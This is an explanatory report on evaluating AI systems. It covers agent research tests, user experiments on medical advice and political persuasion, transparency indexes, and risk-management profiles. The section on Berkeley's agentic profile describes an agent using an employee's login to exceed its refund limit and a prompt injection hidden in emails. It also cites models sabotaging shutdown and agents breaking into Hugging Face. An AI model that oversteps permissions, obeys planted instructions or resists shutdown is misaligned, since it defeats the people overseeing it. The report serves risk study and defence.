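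The setup may still have pushed the agents toward writing up negative results, because they had to hand in a paper and could not just report that they had failed. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, so people who expect the opposite should check the team's interpretation of the logs. Outsiders can fully check only one of the two cases, because the other paper was still unpublished and its logs were private.

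### Longer tasks and newer models

These results are compatible with evidence that agents can work alone for longer and longer. The research group METR publishes a widely cited graph of capability, measured by the length of task that models can complete half the time. But an agent with a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt would complete the same task five times in a row only about 3% of the time.

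Many of the longest successful runs also have a clear target. Kapoor and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which a team of Claude agents built a compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run, for about $20,000. It could compile the core of the Linux operating system, which is easy to check. Prime Intellect, an AI company, reports research runs of up to eight days across 18 models in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The company doubts that the methods they found would necessarily work on larger models.

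No one appears to have repeated either Princeton study on a model released since September 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The newest models on the reliability tracker date from April and May. Other results for Astra measure different things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, with updated software, the model completes tasks on a web-browsing benchmark 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to R&D World, the organization behind the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle benchmark called Astra's score a step change but noted that the benchmark's puzzles are bounded and deterministic, unlike open-ended work.

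The closest thing to a retest is *Introducing AutoResearchExam*, a benchmark of machine learning research from the company Bespoke Labs. Astra led from the start until Anthropic's Fable overtook it near the end of the allotted time. The benchmark measures how quickly agents make progress, not whether experts would accept their papers. Astra may do much better than Opus 4.8 on the Princeton questions, so a government deciding today whether AI can automate AI research should not rely on the summer's rejections alone.

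Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests on more papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. They could not include Fable 5 the first time because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. Without special access from Anthropic, outsiders can't use the model to check the company's claims about AI that builds AI.

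## Experiments with people who use AI

The Princeton tests measured what agents do with little human involvement. A city that offers shop owners a chatbot also needs to know whether they make better decisions with it. An owner might leave out a fact that would change the answer, or get the right answer and ignore it. Advocates of sociotechnical safety claim that testing a model alone can't reveal such failures, and researchers can check that claim through randomized experiments with users.

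Researchers assign people at random to do a task with or without a model. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, education and everything else, so a large difference in their results most likely comes from the model. If people chose for themselves, the chatbot users might simply be better with computers. The researchers also give the model the same task on its own, which lets them calculate two things:

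benefit = people's results with the model − people's results without it

loss in use = the model's results alone − people's results with the model

Suppose a model answers 90% of tax questions correctly on a benchmark, which tests only the model. People answer 50% correctly with its help and 45% without it. The model raises their accuracy by 5 percentage points, but they still score 40 points lower than the model does alone.

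### Medical advice at home

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, reports an experiment that Bean, Payne and colleagues ran from the Oxford Internet Institute. In late 2024 they recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios and imagined being the patient, for example a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants then chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

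Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care. Four others, who did not know the intended answers, listed the plausible conditions. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for the control group, who used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

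| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer includes one | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

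The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly in judging the level of care needed. About 43% of all answers were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

The web summary of the study by Bean and colleagues says that people are "better off" with online searches or their own judgment than with AI. The experiment shows this for naming medical conditions, but not for choosing where to go for care, which probably matters more to a patient's safety.

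Users did not seem to notice the problem. People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, so a company relying on satisfaction surveys could have concluded that its product worked.

### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information in 16. In seven of those, the user added symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Doctors are trained to ask about such things because patients don't know which symptoms matter, but the models' replies often didn't include these questions.

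The models also made mistakes. One recommended calling part of a US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in their scenario were signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only one had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, so missing information may partly explain the different advice.

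Participants also left out some of the models' correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

The scoring exaggerates these losses somewhat. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favors longer answers. The researchers also asked the models directly for every relevant condition, whereas a participant may have asked only what to do next. The results on the level of care don't have this problem, because every answer had to be one of the same five options. The losses on this measure were smaller, and the loss for Llama 3 was not statistically significant.

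Trained users can get much more out of a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial with 68 medical students. Those with a model identified the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for those without. The cases and users differ too much from Oxford's for a direct comparison, but the trial shows that a model need not perform much worse when people use it.

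Even experts can believe a wrong answer from an AI model. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on dermatology questions without telling them that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The model made the physicians more accurate overall, but some of them relied on it when it was wrong.

### Simulated patients

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model play the user. Bean and colleagues tried this too. They gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge and use simple language, and had it consult the same three models in 300 conversations.

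These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, far better than the real participants. They also varied much less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients were either all right or all wrong about the level of care.

The simulation was too optimistic, and it was also barely useful for identifying the difficult scenarios. In scenarios where GPT-4o's simulated users did 10 points better on the level of care, its real users did only about 3 points better on average. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the simulated and real results. Medical licensing exam questions on the same conditions were no better at predicting how real users would do. The models mostly passed them, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while real users had a success rate below 20%.

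The simulated patient had the whole case in its prompt and never had to decide whether a symptom was worth mentioning, which may explain part of the difference. Simulated users also write differently from real ones. In tests of AI agents, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of simulated users' turns and 19.9% of real users' turns. Telling the simulated users to be less polite narrowed some of the gaps in the results. Better prompts may therefore help, but developers would still need to test with real users to find out whether they did.

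### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In politics, the worry is that models will influence their users too much. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured this influence in 76,977 UK adults, also from Prolific. The researchers came from Oxford, three other universities and the UK AI Security Institute. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

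The average effect was 9.4 points, and the conversations lasted about nine minutes. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Testing only the models' written arguments would not have revealed this. But a nine-minute conversation also contains more text than a short message, so the interaction may not explain the whole difference.

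Giving the models personal information so they could tailor their arguments to each person added only 0.43 points to their persuasive effect, although many people fear that AI will persuade this way. A tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Instructing a model to argue with facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive.

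Additional training also made chatbots more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which replies would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the second model chose one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, at least matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without going through a large AI company.

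The most persuasive settings also produced more falsehoods. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling a model to make up information did not significantly increase its effect. More likely, models that make more claims also get more of them wrong.

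### Debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that, unlike the earlier ones, included human persuaders. The experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The first three used ten UK policy questions and measured agreement in the same way as the earlier experiments, but the control group had a neutral chat with an AI. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

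| Persuader | Number | Average shift in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI | 6 models | About 12.9 points |

The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was not statistically significant.

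The AI was only as persuasive as the coached debaters once the researchers limited it to a similar length and speed. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. So the AI's main advantage seems to be how much it can say, and it may argue no better than a debater word for word. The chat software probably added to this advantage, because it stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, both of which a real campaign could do.

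The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The result also doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, since they don't count gifts to charity.

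### Why people's involvement had different effects

The medical chatbot relied on its users to report the symptoms and make the final choice, and they often got one or both wrong. A persuasive chatbot relies on its users much less, because it already has a position to defend and succeeds if the conversation shifts someone's opinion slightly.

People judged the models' statements poorly in both cases. The medical participants were bad at picking out the models' correct suggestions. In the persuasion experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied.

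A developer who tests only the model will therefore overestimate how much a medical chatbot helps the public, and can't measure persuasion at all, because persuasion means changing someone's opinion. This is good evidence for the sociotechnical view. Model tests are still useful, since a chatbot that can't identify the right diagnosis will rarely help anyone find it.

The experiments also suggest safeguards outside the model. A medical chatbot could interview users before advising them, as a doctor does, though Bean and colleagues did not test this. Limiting message length and speed would make a political chatbot less persuasive, but users in the slowed-down condition also felt they had learned less. Someone running their own model could also ignore the limit.

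### How far the results apply

Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each to imagine symptoms they didn't have, so it is hard to know whether real patients would do better or worse. A person in real pain can say where it hurts without checking a written description and has more reason to keep asking questions, but may also be too frightened to think clearly.

Participants in the 2025 persuasion experiments could stop after two exchanges and still receive their fee, but they continued for seven on average, which lessens the concern that payment affected the results. Outside a survey, though, few people may want to argue with a chatbot about policy for that long, and people usually hear political arguments from someone they know.

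The effects also fade. In 2025, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the later experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The researchers had not published a plan for this follow-up in advance. Nobody in these experiments talked to the AI regularly for months, so the results can't show whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

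The medical results are more likely to be out of date, because all three models are from 2024. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with members of the public and current models. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on judging how urgently a patient needs care. They were right 63.6% of the time in an exam format and 70.1% when they could answer freely and the messages were written like a patient's. But the researchers wrote those messages, so the test didn't include real users who might leave something out. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but only another experiment with real users could show how much that helps.

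The persuasion results have more support. The 2026 experiments again found large effects with newer models, though much of the team was the same. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 2,000 people before the 2024 US presidential election. About six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. The shift was smaller than on most policy questions in the UK, perhaps because people hold firmer views about candidates. This experiment is only partly independent confirmation, because Hause Lin also worked on the 2025 UK study.

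Outsiders can rerun the statistical analyses from the 2026 experiments, but they can read only 24 of the conversations. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't let the researchers share the rest, because the transcripts often contain personal data and could be used to train more persuasive models.

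## Public records of what companies disclose and governments enact

Experiments can show how a chatbot affects participants, but only the company that runs it knows how many people use it, what they ask and what happens to their conversations. Companies disclose some of this in privacy policies, technical reports and terms of use, but each company uses its own format. Governments' rules on AI are just as scattered. Several university centers collect these documents and code them, assigning each one scores or labels that can be compared.

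The researchers first choose indicators, which are specific questions with written rules for what counts as an adequate answer. They apply every question to every document, preferably with two people scoring separately, because a rule that seems clear to its author may confuse others. If the two scores differ, the scorers reread the rule and agree on a score. The companies being scored can point out what the researchers missed. The researchers then publish the questions, rules and scores so that others can dispute them.

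### One privacy policy and its score

The Foundation Model Transparency Index applies this method to AI companies. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities created it in 2023. Their term "foundation model" means roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model. The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, covering the resources that go into a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and its distribution and use.

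*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) includes an indicator for whether a company discloses its policy for keeping and deleting users' data. OpenAI received the point because it described its policy in enough detail, but the point does not show whether OpenAI follows it. Anthropic did not receive the point. It had not submitted a report on itself, so the researchers collected its public documents with help from an AI agent. These documents did not make clear how a user's deletion request would affect the training data for Anthropic's current and future models.

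Two researchers scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 89.4%. Had they awarded points just as often but at random, they would have agreed only a little more than half the time. The rules were therefore clear enough to apply consistently, though this doesn't prove they were the right rules.

The companies then saw their scores and could respond. On average, they clarified or corrected their answers on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.7 points, so companies with staff available to respond had an advantage. But an answer alone doesn't earn a point. When asked how it acquires training data, OpenAI listed the public internet, outside partners, users, and its own trainers and researchers, and received a zero, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

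### Why the averages are hard to compare

The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest of three:

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | 100 | The same 100 | 100, of which 9 unchanged |
| Who gathered the information | Researchers | Companies | 7 companies; researchers for the other 6 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
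| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

For the first edition of the index, the researchers searched the internet for information about companies. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked companies to submit reports, partly to avoid missing anything. The companies revealed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which explains much of the 21-point rise in the average score. The researchers published the reports, so the public learned more, but the rise doesn't show that companies had become more open on their own initiative.

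Incomplete searches may also explain some of the low scores in 2023. In 2025, the AI agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed for an average of 13 indicators per company. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so people still had to check its work.

The 17-point fall in 2025 overstates the decline because Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators and adapted another 36, often making them stricter. A company could previously earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

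The set of companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, all scored for the first time, averaged 21.5 points. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from 55.3 to 49.2, but even that comparison mixes old and new questions. Among those nine, IBM rose from 64 to 95, while Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18. Mistral had submitted its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its main model was no longer open-weight.

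Individual disclosures are better evidence of a decline. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power, but in 2025 it named no provider. The Israeli company AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it trained on. Meta still reported what type of chip it used but no longer reported how many. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

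In 2025 the seven companies that submitted reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Part of the difference comes from unpublished information that only a company can supply. But secretive companies may also be less likely to take part. On six indicators that anyone can check, such as whether the model's weights are available, the participants averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5.

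The specific gaps in what companies disclose are more useful than the totals. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four published tests of risks when they released the model, and three published evidence that their safeguards worked. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so a buyer can't tell whether a high benchmark score partly reflects answers the model had already seen.

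The next edition of the index may show whether law can increase disclosure where publicity could not. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Wan and colleagues matched their indicators to the EU's template for that summary. They say the EU incorporated the 2023 index into the Act's transparency requirements. Some influence is plausible, since its first edition appeared during the final negotiations, but other groups were also asking for more disclosure.

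### Archives of laws and platform terms

Georgetown's CSET, better known for its security research, also runs the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA), a publicly searchable collection of more than 1,000 laws, regulations, standards and similar documents from the United States and elsewhere. The archive opened in 2024, and CSET adds plain-English summaries and tags by theme.

AGORA covers only documents that deal directly and substantively with AI, according to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026). It includes general laws that legislators have tailored for AI, but usually leaves out those that merely affect it. This makes the archive manageable, but a user could easily underestimate how much law applies to AI. Someone researching AI hiring software could find laws written for AI in AGORA, but probably not the equality laws that a rejected applicant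 would rely on.

Researchers at MIT's AI Risk Initiative have also scored each AGORA document from 1 to 3 for how extensively it covers each of 24 types of risk and 14 sectors of the economy. Good coverage requires clear, specific references and at least several sentences of description.

These scores measure how extensively a document covers a risk, not how strictly it regulates that risk. A law that bans a dangerous use of AI in one sentence could score lower than a report that discusses the danger for two pages and requires nothing. The archive also includes bills that never passed, so anyone counting documents to measure regulation must first separate these from enacted laws.

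CSET is now expanding the archive with other universities. Purdue's Governance and Responsible AI Lab was already a partner, and teams from MIT's AI Risk Initiative and Carnegie Mellon's EncyclopAIdia are joining. They will help find, screen and annotate documents, while CSET continues to host the archive. The expansion should help the archive add documents faster and cover more countries, but it also makes common coding rules more important, because a tag is only useful if students at Purdue and Carnegie Mellon would apply it to the same laws.

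Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which earlier built the Lumen database of takedown requests, introduced the Transparency Hub through its Applied Social Media Lab in early 2026. The tool focuses on platforms' terms. The event notice in Harvard Law School's *Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society* describes the familiar problem of users hearing that a privacy policy has changed but not how. Tracking such changes could complement an occasional index. If a company quietly removed a promise to delete users' data in January, the next edition of the index might not show it until December.

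### Good paperwork and safe conduct

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, objected from the start that the transparency index really measured how well companies document a commercial product. The machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert published a critique, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), in the same month as the index's first edition. The index team later had him review the 2025 indicators.

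The 2025 edition provides some support for EleutherAI's objection. Almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of sample answers the researchers had sent out. Companies could also earn some points by saying that they lacked the information and naming the business that had it. IBM's score of 95 and Anthropic's 46 therefore can't show whose model is safer. Stanford's center has partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclose these partnerships and say they did not affect the scores, which readers can check against the published reports.

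The index can also miss critical conduct. A company could score 100 without properly isolating AI agents during its own tests, because none of the 100 indicators covers this. OpenAI earned 71% of the points for monitoring its model after release, but its precautions for isolating agents during tests failed before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

Defenders of the index reply that outside scrutiny depends on disclosure. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* argues that policymakers need transparency to design meaningful policies and consumers need it to understand a model's limits or seek redress. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), largely by the same team, points to social media platforms, whose secrecy about user data and moderation made it harder for governments and researchers to assess harm.

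Scrutiny does have to begin with disclosure, since a user can't accuse a company of breaking its deletion policy unless the company has published one. The index has also prompted some companies to say more about promises they had already made. In 2023, companies promised the White House that they would protect their models' weights from theft, but a separate study found that 11 of the 16 signatories had published nothing about this by the end of 2024. Wan and colleagues found that eight of their 13 companies now disclose their security measures, and say that some did so because of the index, though disclosure doesn't prove that the measures work.

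Evidence that publicity can change products is stronger when outsiders test the products themselves. Bommasani and colleagues describe a 2017 audit of face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. It found large differences in performance between demographic groups. When researchers tested again a year later, those three companies had considerably reduced the differences, while systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had large ones. Five companies are too few to prove that the audit caused the improvement, but the comparison suggests that it did.

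A disclosure audit is most useful for deciding what to test next. Some claims will need technical verification, but outsiders can check many others by using the model, if the company lets them.

### Protection for researchers who test models

To learn whether a model would help a criminal, a researcher has to try to get past its safeguards, which the company's terms may forbid. In 2023, companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. More than a year later, according to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, some were paying people who found security flaws, but few offered concrete protection for good-faith safety research. Leading companies' terms still prohibited such research, so researchers risked losing their accounts or being sued.

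*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies make two commitments. A legal safe harbor would protect researchers from some legal liability if they work in good faith, serve the public interest and follow established practices for reporting security flaws. A technical safe harbor would keep companies from closing researchers' accounts for this work. Researchers need both because a company can stop a study without going to court by shutting off access to the model.

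The most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of good faith. Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time allowed this, and it lets a company withdraw protection from anyone whose findings embarrass it. But someone else would have to distinguish researchers from criminals who claim to be researchers, and a mistake could leave a dangerous user with an open account. A company's promise also can't bind prosecutors or other businesses, so legislation would offer broader protection.

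One indicator in the 2025 transparency index is whether a company discloses its policy on legal action against outsiders who evaluate its models in good faith. IBM earned this point, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI did not. IBM's point doesn't show that it has adopted the full proposal, because the indicator doesn't cover account suspensions. It is unclear how many companies have committed to protecting these evaluators from both legal action and account suspensions, or whether any legislature has written these protections into law.

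## Berkeley's risk-management profiles and other expert consultation

The AI Security Initiative, a research group at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, writes risk-management profiles, which adapt a general risk standard to one class of technology. The profiles advise managers at AI companies on what to test, when to delay a release and who may shut a system down. The group draws on published research, industry practice and expert comments, and ultimately on its own judgment.

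### From a general framework to a profile

The general standard is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023. NIST divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and splits each into numbered subcategories. Under Map 1.5, for example, an organization decides how much risk it will tolerate.

NIST wrote the framework for all kinds of AI. The Berkeley researchers identify which of its subcategories matter most for the class of technology they cover, and add instructions where the general guidance falls short. For instance, Manage 2.4 covers switching off a system that misbehaves, but the researchers point out that a developer can't switch off copies of a model after publishing its weights. They therefore advise developers of the most capable models to offer restricted access first, and to publish the weights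 only if no serious problems appear over a sufficient period.

The first profile covers general-purpose models. Its latest version appears to be 1.1, by Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. They single out nine steps as the minimum for anyone using the profile:

| Function | What the organization does | Berkeley's high-priority steps |
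|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and assigns responsibilities | Take on the tasks it is best placed to do; report risks to users, regulators and others |
| Map | Identifies risks in their setting | Set limits on unacceptable risk; list foreseeable uses and misuses; look for possible severe or catastrophic harm |
| Measure | Tests how safe, secure and fair a system is | Have testers attack the model; track important risks that no one can measure yet |
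| Manage | Decides which risks to avoid, reduce or accept | Review the other steps before major decisions to build or release; apply controls such as outside audits |

The profile is mainly for the few companies that build the largest models. It also covers models they never plan to release, because anyone with access could misuse those too. A business that builds a product on someone else's model needs only part of the guidance, and Barrett and colleagues expect that business's costs to be small.

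### Where to set the limit

Barrett and colleagues want developers to treat a risk as unacceptable if it has a "substantial probability" of severe harm and they have not adequately reduced it. A developer can express its limit as a number, a description or both. For the most advanced models, Barrett and colleagues suggest adding a margin of safety, as engineers do in other fields. For example, a developer might decide that a model able to complete half the tasks in a hacking test would be too dangerous to release. It could then set its limit at 35%, because its testers may have missed some of what the model can do.

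Allowing descriptions is sensible because probability estimates for unprecedented disasters are unreliable. But the profile doesn't define "substantial", so one company could set the threshold at a 1% chance of disaster and another at 10%, and both could claim to follow it. Smuha and colleagues objected to similar discretion in the draft AI Act. Barrett and colleagues partly address this problem by telling companies to consider widely shared views of unacceptable risk as well as their own tolerance, though a company still decides which views count.

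A separate document matches the guidance to other rules, including the AI Act, the international standard ISO/IEC 23894 and companies' commitments to the White House. A company that follows one of these can see which parts of the profile it has already covered, but following the profile doesn't prove that the company meets its legal duties. These comparisons also go out of date quickly. Version 1.1 lists reporting requirements under a US executive order that President Trump revoked in the month the profile came out, and it predates the EU's Code of Practice.

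### What the agentic profile adds

In version 1.1, Barrett and colleagues put off guidance on AI agents because they didn't know enough about how agents worked in practice. In February 2026, Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four co-authors from the Berkeley group published a separate profile for AI agents. The advertising trade site PPC Land (2026) describes it in detail.

The agentic profile sorts agents into six levels of autonomy, from L0, where a person controls everything directly, to L5, where people only observe. The top two levels need extra safeguards, including emergency shutdown and full activity logs. The Berkeley researchers also want developers to test groups of agents, because an agent that is safe alone may contribute to harm when it works with others. They also assign responsibilities to vendors, business customers and end users. Developers should treat an agent as untrusted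 and confine it to a closed environment if they can't see its reasoning clearly enough.

In a hypothetical example, an airline's AI agent is allowed to issue refunds of up to $200, but it finds an employee's login and uses it to approve a $900 refund. The airline could apply the two profiles to this risk as follows.

Under *govern*, the airline decides before launch how much autonomy the agent has and which tools it can use. The airline also names the person who approves changes to the agent's permissions and the people who can shut it down.

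Under *map*, staff work out what the agent could reach, including by combining its abilities. For example, if it can both read customers' emails and issue refunds, a fraudster could hide instructions in an email to get the agent to pay him, even though each ability may seem harmless alone. The airline decides not to accept any use of an employee's login, whatever the amount.

Under *measure*, testers send the agent such emails. They also disable some of its tools and give it tight deadlines to see whether it looks for a way around its limits. They record failed attempts too, since one that fails today may work after the next software update.

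Under *manage*, the airline blocks everything it has not specifically allowed. Security specialists call this least privilege, and version 1.1 already recommended it. The agentic profile adds live monitoring with automatic shutdown. If the agent tries to use the employee's login, the system alerts staff and cuts off the agent's access to payments. Staff find the cause before they turn the agent back on.

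Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework for managing the risks of agents, but argues that its controls suit simpler systems. A human checkpoint after a set number of actions may come after the agent has already made the important decisions. Shutting down an agent doesn't stop other agents it has given work to. Fixed permissions fit poorly when an agent's tasks keep changing.

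The criticism of checkpoints seems overstated. According to PPC Land, the Berkeley researchers also recommend checking an agent's plans before it carries them out and having people review high-risk actions. The point about delegation is stronger. If the airline's agent had already passed the $900 refund to a second agent with its own login, shutting down the first would not stop the payment. The profile recommends securing delegation, but the airline would still need a way to cancel tasks in progress. Fixed permissions should work well for an agent that only issues refunds, but less well for a research assistant that needs new tools every day.

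The Stanford commentary recommends its author's own list of 48 controls, but offers no test results showing they work better. Either set would need testing against agents that resist the controls. The Berkeley researchers cite tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100.

### How the group reviewed and tested its drafts

Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2023) report in *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* that more than 100 people from industry, government, universities and civil society gave feedback on the first version of the general-purpose profile. The team held online workshops and interviews, and posted drafts for public comment. Version 1.1 names many commenters but not their employers, so readers can't easily tell how many worked for the companies the guidance would affect.

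The researchers also applied the first version to GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. For each high-priority step, they rated the developer's adherence high, medium or low, or marked it unclear if they found too little information. They later tested the draft of version 1.1 on newer models.

This is a useful check on whether the steps are specific enough to apply to a real model. But the researchers used only public information about finished models, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledged in 2023, so a company that tested thoroughly but published little could receive a poor rating. They also evaluated their own guidance. A better trial would have a developer follow the profile while building a model and record the resources each step required, which decisions it changed and which instructions its engineers could not carry out.

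### Citation, adoption and reduced harm

Other researchers cite the profiles. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) lists the agentic profile among its references. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites Barrett and colleagues' 2025 work among independent proposals for managing AI risk. Madkour and Newman also co-authored that paper, so the second citation is weak evidence that the work has reached people outside the group.

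It is unclear whether any developer has changed its procedures to follow a profile, any standards body has used a profile's text, or any regulator has required its steps. Similar practices at a developer are not enough to show adoption, because Barrett and colleagues based some of their guidance on what OpenAI, DeepMind and Hugging Face were already doing. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, four years before the first profile recommended staged releases.

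Berkeley's influence on NIST is also hard to establish. The Berkeley group hoped to inform NIST's own profile for generative AI, which came out in July 2024, eight months after Berkeley's first version. Some influence is plausible, but the documented borrowing was by Berkeley, whose version 1.1 includes actions from NIST's profile.

Reduced harm is the hardest of the three to show. Suppose one developer in twenty has a serious incident each year, and following a profile halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year, researchers would need about 900 developers that follow the profile and 900 that don't, but only a handful of companies build the largest models. Researchers could more realistically study frequent events, such as an agent's attempts to use forbidden tools, and compare how many succeed before and after a company adopts the controls.

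The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face confirmed that agents exceeding their permissions are a real danger, but it did not test whether Berkeley's controls would have stopped them.

### Investors and risk specialists at Oxford

*The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, draws on six roundtables with 62 institutional investors and on 60 interviews. The investors came from 12 countries in Europe, North America and Asia. Most belonged to stewardship teams, which push for changes in how a company is run when their fund owns shares in it.

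The organizers asked what investors could try to achieve and what support they would need. The people consulted can describe what they ask of company boards and what information they lack. Most of them deal with publicly traded shares, so they probably know less about how to influence a privately owned AI developer. The questions also presupposed a role for investors, so the answers can't show whether investors in general want one.

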